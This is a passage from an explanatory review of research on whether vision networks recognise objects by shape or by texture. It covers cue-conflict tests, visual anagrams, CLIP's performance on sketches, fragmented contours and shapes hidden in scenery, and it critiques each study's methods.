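The researchers tested a standard ResNet-50, two more with training meant to increase shape bias, and two vision transformers. Without the 3D cues, the networks classified by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. People were told to name shapes in one block of trials and textures in another, and they reached 87% and 56%. A network instead gave a single answer, which could match only one cue. This difference doesn't explain the networks' poor results on shape, because they would have reached only 62% even if every texture answer had counted as a shape answer.

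With the 3D cues, the networks' shape answers rose from 35% to 46% and their texture answers fell to 19%. People's accuracy on shape rose to 92%. The networks' average shape bias rose from 56% to 70%, but only part of this rise came from recognising more shapes. The drop in texture answers alone would have raised it to 65%.

The 3D cues did not improve people's accuracy on familiar viewpoints, such as a side view of an elephant, where they scored 95% with or without the cues. On unfamiliar viewpoints, the cues raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained 12 points on familiar views and 8 on unfamiliar ones. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's 3D structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. The human results are weak evidence for this, because people who already score 95% on familiar views have little room to improve.

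The researchers also fine-tuned one of the vision transformers to name the shapes. It had classified 62% of the shaded objects by shape. Retraining only its last layer raised that to at least 95%, so the earlier layers must already have contained plenty of information about shape. However, the test included pictures from the training set, and the rest showed the same 100 objects, so the result doesn't show how well the model would recognise the shape of a new object, such as a different elephant.

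The standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on the textured outlines, far above its 22% on Geirhos and colleagues' pictures. The ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and restyled photographs was only slightly higher, at 58%. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) had already suggested that the older pictures might favour texture partly because style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which gives a network much more texture to use. Cutler and colleagues' objects had a plain black background.

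### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also object that the textures transferred in the cue-conflict test include colours and bits of outline, so a network that follows them isn't necessarily using texture. They add that the icons participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs instead of setting two cues against each other. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. They tested 20 people and 12 networks. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

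| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The fine shuffle reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Better training considerably reduced the reliance on local shape, and CLIP came very close to people.

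But people and networks can use a cue without needing it. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy on photographs cut into nine shuffled pieces, presumably because one piece often contained something as distinctive as a cat's face. They may still use the whole outline when it is there. Similarly, a network could follow texture whenever shape and texture conflict and still recognise most objects once the texture is removed.

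The amount of damage also matters. Shuffling 36 squares may simply ruin a photograph more than smoothing it does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this with a fixed set of measurements of coarse and fine detail. Let $J$ be how far apart the categories lie on these measurements, divided by how spread out the pictures are within each category. The damage is

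$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If $J$ falls from 2 to 1.5, for instance, the damage is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and, instead of shuffling them, disrupted shape with a warp that pushes parts of the picture in different directions. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warp. The researchers see this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least for these two changes.

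It is unclear how much of the reversal comes from matching the damage, because Jiang and colleagues also used warping and blurring in place of the shuffling and smoothing that Burgert and colleagues had used to test people. In a preliminary test without matching, four of the five networks already did worse on blurred photographs than on warped ones. Blurring also softens edges, so it weakens shape as well as texture. Matching the damage from the original shuffling and smoothing would test the effect of matching more directly.

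The two sets of results may be compatible. A network that relied on short stretches of edge would do badly when shuffling cut through these edges or blurring weakened them. It would do better when a warp moved them or a filter smoothed only the surfaces between them. Both studies found this pattern in ResNet-50.

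## Silhouettes and rearranged parts

A network that recognised bears only by the shape of their ears could still show a high shape bias, because the ears are part of the outline, but it would have learned very little about how a bear is put together. To test whether networks use an object's global shape, researchers rearrange its parts, or keep the arrangement and alter the fine detail.

### Scrambled silhouettes

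In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) ran five experiments on two early convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-19. In the first, they filled the silhouette of one object with the surface of another, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and showed 40 of these pictures to VGG-19. The network's first choice matched the shape in five pictures, the texture in four and neither in the other 31. On average, it ranked the correct label for the shape 209th out of 1,000, although people in pilot studies named all the shapes easily.

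VGG-19 gave the shape a higher probability than the texture in 14 of the 20 pictures with man-made outlines, but in 3 of the 20 with animal outlines. This may be because a trombone has a similar outline in most photographs, while a camel's outline changes when it walks or lies down.

The next three experiments used glass figurines, outline drawings and black silhouettes. The networks could not classify the figurines or the outlines, but they got some of the silhouettes right. An outline drawing of an elephant has the same global shape as its silhouette, so a network that relied on global shape should have done about equally well on both. Their local edges differ, because the edge of a silhouette has black on one side and white on the other, while a drawn line has white on both sides.

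The researchers therefore suspected that the networks were responding to short stretches of edge, and they tested this in the fifth experiment. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes two ways they altered silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. One was to scramble the parts, which destroyed the global shape but preserved many of the local edges. The other was to change the contour locally while preserving the global shape.

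People identified only 28% of the scrambled objects, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Changing the contour instead caused people no difficulty, but the networks stopped giving correct answers.

The changed contours are a clear case of missing invariance, since a bear with an altered outline is still a bear. The scrambled silhouettes are harder to judge because a bear in pieces has no obvious correct label. If the correct label is still "bear", the networks were more accurate than the people. The result is good evidence that people and networks used different information, but it doesn't show that the networks were wrong.

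People don't always depend this heavily on arrangement. They did almost as well as usual when Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into nine squares and shuffled them, but a square of a photograph contains far more detail than a piece of a silhouette, which is just a black patch with some edge.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the networks had some access to local shape but none to global shape. They also describe a "latency problem", in which a network may contain information about shape but not use it because other features are more useful for classifying ordinary photographs. Their experiments show what two networks learned to use in ordinary training, but not what convolutional networks could learn from other pictures or whether the later layers of a different network would do better.

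### Mismatched halves

A scrambled silhouette is obviously broken. In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tried a less drastic change, described in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). Baker and Elder cut each silhouette in half along a horizontal line, flipped the bottom half left to right and rejoined the halves, so an animal's head might face left while its legs face right. Almost all the original contour remains, except where the halves meet.

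*Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*, a trade article about the study, reports that these figures, which the researchers called "Frankensteins", confused people but not convolutional networks. According to York University's announcement of the research, *Study* (2022), Elder thinks this difference could be dangerous in real applications of AI.

The experiment supports the 2018 finding with a milder change that leaves the object in one piece. Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette has no effect, and that a solid black figure can hide small differences in arrangement. But people detected the change in the same kind of figure the networks were tested on, so neither problem easily explains why the networks did not.

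Like the scrambled figures, the mismatched ones have the drawback that they have no new correct answer. A network that labels one a bear has ignored the arrangement, but "bear" is still the best label available.

### Sixteen pieces, two objects

Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem by making pictures whose pieces form a different object when rearranged. In one example, 16 square pieces that make a wolf can be rearranged to make an elephant. The rearrangement changes the correct answer, so a network that still answers "wolf" is wrong.

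The researchers made these pairs, which they call visual anagrams, with a diffusion model. This is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, guided by a description in words. For the wolf and the elephant, the method works like this:

1. Choose a random way of rearranging the squares of a 4 by 4 grid. There are about 21 trillion possible orders.
2. Start with a picture of pure noise. The generator estimates what to remove to make it look more like a wolf.
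3. Rearrange the squares of the same noisy picture. The generator now estimates what to remove to make this version look more like an elephant.
4. Put the squares of the second estimate back in the original order, combine the two estimates, and use the result to remove some of the noise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, along with the estimate for the wolf, until the picture is clean.

At every step the generator has to produce a compromise, such as a dark curve that can form part of a wolf's back in one place and part of an elephant's trunk in another. The finished picture is 256 pixels wide, so each piece is 64 by 64 pixels. All the descriptions specified a painting with a "simple black paint texture" on a grey background, which keeps the colours and surfaces similar across objects.

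The wolf and elephant pictures contain the same brushstrokes and short edges, except where neighbouring pieces meet. A network that only detected which pieces were present would give both pictures the same label.

### Counting only complete pairs

A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects. Let $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ be the two pictures in pair $i$, let $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ be their correct names, and let $f(x)$ be the model's answer for picture $x$. With $N$ pairs, the Configural Shape Score (CSS) is

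$$\text{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left(f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise, so the score is simply the share of complete pairs.

The pictures show nine categories of object, and the researchers convert each model's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels into a choice among these nine. Nine categories give 72 ordered pairs of different objects, and the published scores match whole numbers of pairs out of 72. A model guessing at random would name one picture correctly one time in nine and both pictures one time in 81, for a score of about 1.2%.

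Scoring complete pairs prevents a model from doing well by ignoring the arrangement. Suppose a model gives both pictures in every pair the same label, which is always right for one of them. Its accuracy on single pictures is 50%, far above the 11% expected from guessing, but its CSS is zero. The contrast sets described earlier use the same kind of scoring for language tasks.

Unlike shape bias, the CSS can't rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture.

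The two pictures in a pair still don't contain exactly the same local information. Rearranging the pieces creates new edges where they meet. The researchers also crop each picture from 256 to 224 pixels before testing, which removes 16 pixels from every side, or a quarter of a piece's width. Twelve of the 16 pieces lie on the border, and rearranging can change which ones, so the crop can remove different parts of each picture. In principle, a network could use these small differences to tell the pictures apart.

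Doshi and colleagues tested whether local clues at the joins were enough by using BagNet, a convolutional network that can use only small windows of the picture. Some of its windows cover the joins, yet it scored around chance, so very small clues don't solve the task. But a model might succeed by combining two or three neighbouring pieces, enough to make out a wolf's muzzle and eye, without using the arrangement of all 16. Covering most of the pieces and checking how many a model needs would help show whether this happens.

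### Similar accuracy, very different scores

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and mixtures of the two. Some were almost insensitive to how the pieces were arranged, while the best scored close to people who took the same test. The best models were all vision transformers from the DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP families. The table compares three of the models.

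| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CSS | Complete pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on category labels | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with text | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on pictures alone | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |

The first two models have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but SigLIP named more than three times as many complete pairs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well a model uses the arrangement of parts. The test had only 72 pairs, but this difference is much too large to be due to chance. At a score near 78%, chance variation is typically about five points, so small gaps between the best models and people could be due to chance.

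The weaker transformer was somewhat sensitive to arrangement. It named both objects in 17 pairs (23.61%), which a model that used only the pieces could not have done unless the joins and cropped edges helped it. If its answers to the two pictures in a pair were independent, it would have named about 49% of the single pictures correctly. The same rough assumption gives about 88% for SigLIP.

Because the two designs are so similar, training is the likely cause of the gap. Doshi and colleagues suggest that learning to match pictures with text, or learning from pictures without labels, encourages a model to build a consistent representation of the whole picture. This is plausible, but the models also learned from different pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the training task. Separating them would require training the same transformer design in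 each way on the same pictures.

### Shape bias without global shape

Across all the models, the correlation between CSS and shape bias was 0.64, so each score accounts for about 41% (0.64²) of the variation in the other. Models with a strong shape bias tend to do better on the anagrams, but there are many exceptions.

Doshi and colleagues tested three ways of raising a network's shape bias. The first was training on restyled photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues had done. The second was adversarial training, which uses pictures with small changes chosen to cause as many errors as possible. The third was allowing only the most active units in each layer to pass on their output. All three raised shape bias considerably but improved CSS only slightly or not at all.

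One explanation is that these networks switched from relying on texture to relying on local shapes, such as short edges. Such a network would classify a cat with elephant skin as a cat because of its ears, but would still fail to distinguish the wolf from the elephant when both contain the same pieces. This would also fit Burgert and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape.

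Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the design of convolutional networks biases them towards texture, and that more data or altered training pictures won't remove the bias. The anagram results offer some support, since training on restyled pictures hardly helped and the best models were all transformers. But one transformer scored only 23.61%, so changing the design is not enough. The anagram results also don't rule out that a convolutional network would do much better with training like SigLIP's.

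### Near and far patches

Blocking some of the exchanges of information between patches in a vision transformer can show which exchanges the model depends on. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide.

The researchers changed one layer at a time. Each patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps, counting horizontal and vertical moves, in the "attend inside" condition, and only from patches further away in the "attend outside" condition. The extra vector, from which the classifier computes its answer, could still receive information from every patch. They then measured how much that vector changed and how far the CSS fell.

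Restricting patches to their neighbours changed the vector substantially and lowered the score, and the effect was strongest in the middle layers. Restricting them to distant patches made little or no difference. Doshi and colleagues conclude that exchanges over distances of more than two patches are necessary and sufficient for the model's performance.

The two conditions are not equally severe, though. A patch has at most 12 others within two steps, so, counting itself, it can use at most 13 of the 256 patches when it attends inside, but at least 243 when it attends outside. Losing 243 patches would probably do more harm than losing 13, wherever they were. Limiting each patch to 13 distant ones would make the comparison fairer.

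The same restriction to nearby patches disrupted ViT-B/16, the transformer with the low CSS, less than it disrupted DINOv2. If cutting off most of the patches were harmful in itself, it should have affected both models about equally. The difference makes it more likely that DINOv2 depends more on exchanges between distant patches.

"Distant" patches three or four steps apart can still belong to the same piece of the anagram, since each piece is 64 pixels wide and two patches cover only 28. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond each patch's immediate surroundings, but not whether that information has to come from across the whole picture.

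"Sufficient" is also too strong, because the researchers blocked exchanges between neighbouring patches in only one layer at a time, so the patches could still exchange information in all the others. A model that never combined neighbouring patches might not recognise anything.

Doshi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations at different depths and found a shift around the middle from local features to the overall arrangement, which supports the idea that the middle layers matter. Models with a high CSS also did better on several other tests. For example, they relied more on the object than on the background and coped better with noise. These results make the CSS more useful as a general measure, but they don't show that better use of arrangement caused the other improvements.

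### More than 200 networks on silhouettes

In September 2026, first author Mugihiko Kato and a team led by Biyu He of New York University published a larger comparison in *iScience*. They started with 240 pictures in 48 everyday categories, according to the Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026). They altered the pictures to separate global shape, internal parts and texture as sources of information, according to *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026).

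The study represented global shape with solid black silhouettes that had no internal detail, and texture with surfaces, such as fur, that had no recognisable outline. A third kind of picture was filled with many small objects side by side, which kept their internal details but removed the usual single outline. Geirhos and colleagues had used a similar arrangement of bottles as a texture.

Kato and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks that differed widely in design and training. People did better than every network whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. No network fully reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions.

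The second finding is weaker evidence of a failure than the first, because a network that recognised silhouettes as well as people do, but recognised fur better, would also differ from the human pattern. Matching people matters for a theory of human vision, but a program might do better by using every cue it can.

The news reports give no scores and don't name the best networks, so it is unclear how far behind people even the closest network was on silhouettes. The reports also refer only to "deep neural networks", so it is unclear whether the study included multimodal models such as GPT or Gemini.

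Some mistakes were strange. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats that AI labelled as crossword puzzles. "Crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so Firestone's point about models having to choose from a fixed list applies here too.

Voss presents the weakness as structural and says that more data or larger models won't solve it. But the leading explanation in the same article is that the networks were trained on large collections of photographs, in which texture reliably predicts the label. If that is the cause, training on different pictures might help a lot. Testing many designs makes it unlikely that the weakness comes from one faulty design, but the networks could still share a cause, such as having learned mostly from photographs in which solid black objects are rare.

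### Can both results be right?

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The best models came close to people on the anagrams and every network did worse than people on silhouettes, but a model can be close to the human level and still below it. Without scores from the silhouette test, nobody can tell whether the gap was larger there.

The studies may also have tested different models. If the 200 networks didn't include SigLIP, DINOv2 or similar transformers, the results don't conflict. A test of mostly older networks would be expected to find a gap throughout, because many models also scored poorly on the anagrams.

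Even if the same models were in both studies, they could do well on one test and badly on the other, because the pictures contain different information. An anagram has painted detail inside the outline, so a model can use the relative positions of an eye, an ear and a leg. A silhouette has only its outer edge, without the internal contours and shading that Cutler and colleagues emphasise. A model that is good at combining internal parts could therefore still be poor at recognising silhouettes.

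Silhouettes also look less like ordinary pictures than the anagrams do. Large collections of web images contain many paintings, so a painted wolf may be fairly familiar to a model trained on them, even if its pieces fit together oddly. A model might fail on a wolf silhouette because the surface detail is missing, rather than because it doesn't use the shape.

The anagram test is also easier because it has only nine categories. A model can name an elephant correctly by ruling out eight alternatives, which takes less information about shape than choosing among 48 or 1,000 categories. A short list helps people too, but it usually helps a weak observer more than one who is already close to perfect.

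The human score on the anagrams may also be lower than people could achieve on better pictures. The generator has to make each piece fit two objects, so some of the pictures are bound to be awkward compromises. If people failed to recognise some of these, models would have a lower score to match. The pictures might also favour the models because a neural network made them, and the features it generates for a wolf, for example, may be easier for other networks to recognise than for people.

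The anagrams are the better evidence about whether models use the arrangement of parts, because the pieces stay the same while the right answer changes. They make it hard to argue that neural networks in general can use only local features, which was a reasonable conclusion about AlexNet and VGG-19 in 2018. But they are weak evidence that the best models recognise a whole outline as people do, and the silhouette results give some reason to doubt it.

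For a direct comparison, researchers could trace the outline of each painted wolf and elephant, fill it with black, and show both versions to SigLIP, DINOv2 and a group of people, with the same nine answers to choose from. If the models did worse than people only on the black versions, that would suggest they rely on the painted detail inside the outline. If they matched people on both, the gap in the 2026 study would more likely come from its larger set of categories or its choice of networks.

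## Sketches, broken outlines and the effect of more training data

A pencil sketch of a guitar has no wood grain, shine or colour, so a network that has learned only from photographs has to recognise it by its lines. Early networks were bad at this. Later ones are much better, but they learned from enormous collections of web images that include many drawings. They may have learned what guitars have in common in any style, or learned photographed and sketched guitars more or less separately.

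### From ImageNet to CLIP

ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021). Drawings were therefore a convenient out-of-distribution test for networks trained on ImageNet, and researchers assembled two large collections of them.

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50,000 sketch-like images in the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of those categories. The images came from searches of the photo site Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", and online workers picked out the correct results. With only 200 categories, the workers did not have to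 distinguish between cartoons of similar breeds, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

*Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports that AlexNet classified only 12% of the sketches correctly. Training on Geirhos and colleagues' restyled photographs raised its score to at most 18%. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports that ResNet-50, a stronger model, scored 36% on ImageNet-R.

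CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images, did far better than AlexNet. One version got 42% of ImageNet-Sketch and 69% of ImageNet-R right. Comparing it with AlexNet exaggerates its lead on sketches, because AlexNet is weak on photographs too. A fairer comparison is with other networks trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy on sketches rises predictably with their accuracy on photographs. One that gets 68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP got three times as many, although its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was only 63%.

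### Removing the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP did well on test sketches because its training data contained very similar pictures. They found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

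The researchers measured the similarity $s(t,x)$ between a test picture $t$ and a training picture $x$ by comparing the vectors that an existing CLIP model produced for them. They then removed $x$ from the web images if, for any test picture $t$,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z).$$

The researchers started with about 200 million web images, after dropping near-repeats, and added ImageNet's training pictures. They then removed the web images that were too similar to the test sketches. If the ImageNet training picture most similar to a sketched guitar had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every web image with a similarity to that sketch above 0.6. This left a collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on each reduced collection.

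| Training images removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million too close to ImageNet-R | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| 12.4 million too close to any of six test sets | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data lowered its score on that test by only about five points. Its lead over the 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained network fell from 36 points to about 31, so it kept 85% of the lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

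But this method left many sketches in the training data. It might remove a sketch of a dog that closely resembled a test picture while keeping rougher sketches of dogs and various sketches of cats. The researchers acknowledged this. They thought that removing a whole style would require a nearly perfect program for detecting it, and that it was unclear what to count as a sketch, such as whether to include a photograph of a tattoo.

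### Removing every drawing

A year later, several of the same researchers tried it anyway in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, counting those with fine surface texture as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixed or unclear cases (including many tattoos) as ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images, used them to sort the rest of the collection, and kept only the images classified with high confidence. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also found that at least 11 million renditions had remained after the earlier removal of close matches.

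The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images each. They used the classifiers to remove images of the wrong kind from five test collections of natural images and seven of renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and then tested each model on them. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
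|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none, although it was slightly more accurate than the randomly trained model on natural images. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs didn't reduce it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP trained only on photographs generalises to drawings about as poorly as ImageNet-trained networks do.

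Relatively few drawings can make a large difference. The researchers estimate that renditions made up only 8% to 14% of the random web images, or roughly 5 to 8 million pictures. The random set also contained many ambiguous images, which could have helped, but the last row of the table shows that clear renditions are enough. The researchers didn't control which objects appeared in each set. Cartoons may show animals more often than photographs do, for instance, and so give the model extra training on some test categories. That seems unlikely to explain a gain of 23 points, since accuracy on natural images hardly changed.

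The two experiments are broadly consistent because CLIP needed sketches in its training data, but not near-copies of the test sketches. It generalised from some drawings to others that were fairly different, but much less well from photographs to drawings. Photographs still helped, since models that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score.

It is still unclear whether CLIP needs drawings of each particular object. If a training set had photographs of dogs and cats and sketches of cats, but no sketches of dogs, a model that had learned how sketches differ from photographs in general should be able to recognise a sketched dog. Success would be much stronger evidence of abstraction than a high score on ImageNet-Sketch. Neither experiment tests this, because one left many sketches of all kinds in the training data and the other removed them all. Researchers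 could test it by removing every drawing of a hundred categories and keeping the drawings of the others.

Adults have also seen thousands of drawings, so their skill with sketches does not prove that people could recognize sketches from experience with real objects alone.

### When the training data is secret

These experiments were possible because LAION is public. OpenAI has not released the images it used to train CLIP, so outsiders can't check whether they included fewer sketches than LAION. Having fewer sketches could explain why OpenAI's model got 42% of ImageNet-Sketch right, against 49% for a version trained on LAION, even though the two were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

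The same problem affects GPT, Gemini and other commercial models. As with ClockBench, outsiders can't tell from a high score on sketches how well such a model would handle a new style. They still couldn't tell if the company said it had removed the test pictures from its training data, because removing 8.3 million of the closest images lowered CLIP's score by only five points.

### Outlines broken into fragments

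*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) used pictures that are much less common on the web. Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, started with photographs of 48 objects in 12 categories, including bananas, boots and sewing machines. They extracted each object's contours and replaced them with separate dots or short line segments. The pictures had nine levels of detail, from the most fragments that would fit without overlapping down to 12% of that number.

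Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and chose one of the 12 categories. Half saw dots and half saw segments. The researchers also tested 1,038 networks. Those that already produced ImageNet labels needed no extra training for the test. In a second version, the researchers gave each network a new final classifier, trained on 120 other fragmented pictures with the same level of detail.

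People's accuracy followed a simple curve. If $x$ is the percentage of fragments shown, it was roughly

$$0.29 \ln x - 0.51.$$

Doubling the number of fragments added about 20 percentage points, compared with about 3 for networks without extra training and 6 for those with a new classifier. The table gives values calculated from the fitted curves. Guessing would score 8%.

| Fragments shown | People | Networks, no extra training | Networks, new classifier |
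|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With 35% of the fragments, networks with a new classifier scored about four times chance on Lonnqvist and colleagues' curve, although the researchers describe them as barely above chance. The networks' output evidently contained some information about the broken shapes that their original classifiers didn't use. But people still gained far more from each additional fragment, and they hadn't practiced with fragmented pictures of the test categories beforehand.

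GPT-4o was an exception. Given the same instructions as the people, it came close to human accuracy without extra training, although the researchers don't give its exact score. In a later presentation of the experiment, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) say that all the networks fell far below people, but they don't mention GPT-4o. Even excluding GPT-4o, "far below" is too strong for the best networks with new classifiers. The most accurate averaged 55% across all the pictures, including unbroken outlines and colour photographs, compared with 59% for the average person.

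In *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception*, Tang and Ley (2023) used simpler pictures, regular polygons with parts of their edges missing, and also found a difference between networks and people.

### Does more data teach a model to join the pieces?

The size of a network's training set was the best predictor of its accuracy on the fragmented objects, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation for computation per picture was 0.33, and the type of design mattered less than either. Networks came near human accuracy only with training sets of around five billion images.

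Lonnqvist and colleagues think that large training sets teach networks contour integration, the joining of separate pieces into a continuous outline. They base this on comparing networks' accuracy on segments and on dots. Segments should be easier to join because they point along the outline. People and most networks did better with segments, and the advantage tended to be larger for networks with more training data (a correlation of 0.59) and for networks that did better on the task overall.

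This doesn't quite show that the networks joined the pieces. Unlike a dot, a single segment indicates the edge's direction at that point. A network could use many of these local directions without reconstructing the whole outline.

The size of a training set is also hard to separate from its content. ImageNet excludes drawings, while the largest training sets come from the web and contain millions of them, so the correlation might partly reflect practice with line drawings. Size alone probably accounts for some of the correlation, because the researchers trained 514 networks themselves, many on subsets of collections like ImageNet. They also found that adding complete outlines to a small network's training had almost no effect on its shape bias or on its advantage with segments. This is evidence against the simplest version of the line-drawing explanation, but outlines extracted by a program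 are less varied than drawings made by people. Testing Mayilvahanan and colleagues' CLIP models on the fragmented objects would be a good way to check whether drawings contribute, since some of those models learned from natural images alone.

Adding fragmented pictures to the small network's training helped it recognise such pictures and raised its shape bias above that of a ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs. It also made the network slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour pictures.

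Herzog and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the experiment. The networks recognised all the colour photographs correctly, so recognising objects evidently doesn't require joining broken contours. They ask whether the two might be separate processes in people as well.

### Shapes made from scenery

The houses and streets in a picture of a medieval village can be arranged to form the outline of a bear. People usually notice both the village and the bear. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) made thousands of such pictures for a test called IllusionBench. They gave an image generator a description of a scene and a black-and-white picture of a shape. An add-on called ControlNet then steered the generator so that light and dark parts of the scene followed the shape.

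The test has three sets of pictures, each using 11 kinds of scene. One contains 6,864 pictures of 16 types of object, another uses the logos of 21 brands, and the third uses 456 emojis in six broad categories such as "animal". Sixty people checked random samples and got between 95.6% and 97.2% right.

Most of the multimodal models named the hidden shape in only 10% to 30% of the pictures, and nearly all of them named the scene more often than the shape. GPT-4o was the best at finding shapes in all three sets. The models chose from a list of possible answers, and guessing among the 16 objects would be right about 6% of the time. The models could also recognise the original black-and-white shapes, so it was the scenery that made the shapes hard for them to find. This makes the result easier to interpret than many failures on silhouettes.

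Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing the human and model scores directly, because people received an explanation of the task with several solved examples, while the models got only a short prompt. The human scores show that people can see the shapes, but not how many would spot them without being told what to look for.

The researchers also gave five models up to eight solved examples in the prompt, which hardly changed their tendency to name the scene. For most models, including an example of the right shape in a different scene made no difference or made their answers worse. A lack of instructions therefore can't be the whole problem for these models, although some of them were generally poor at learning from examples. The five models did not include GPT-4o.

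*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained CLIP on pictures from five kinds of scene, such as forests and oceans, and tested it on six others, such as cities and museums, with different drawings of the 16 objects. Training only a new final layer gave an average accuracy of 22%, while retraining the whole network gave 73%. CLIP's original output apparently contained little easily usable information about the hidden shapes, but the network could learn to extract it.

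This is better evidence of abstraction than most of the clock fine-tuning results, because CLIP's new skill carried over to scenes it had not trained on. Changing the scene while keeping the category the same may have helped the network learn what to ignore. But ControlNet generated all the IllusionBench pictures, so CLIP may have learned how ControlNet hides a shape. Testing CLIP on pictures that hide the same 16 objects by another method would show whether it had.

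### Hidden shapes since 2024

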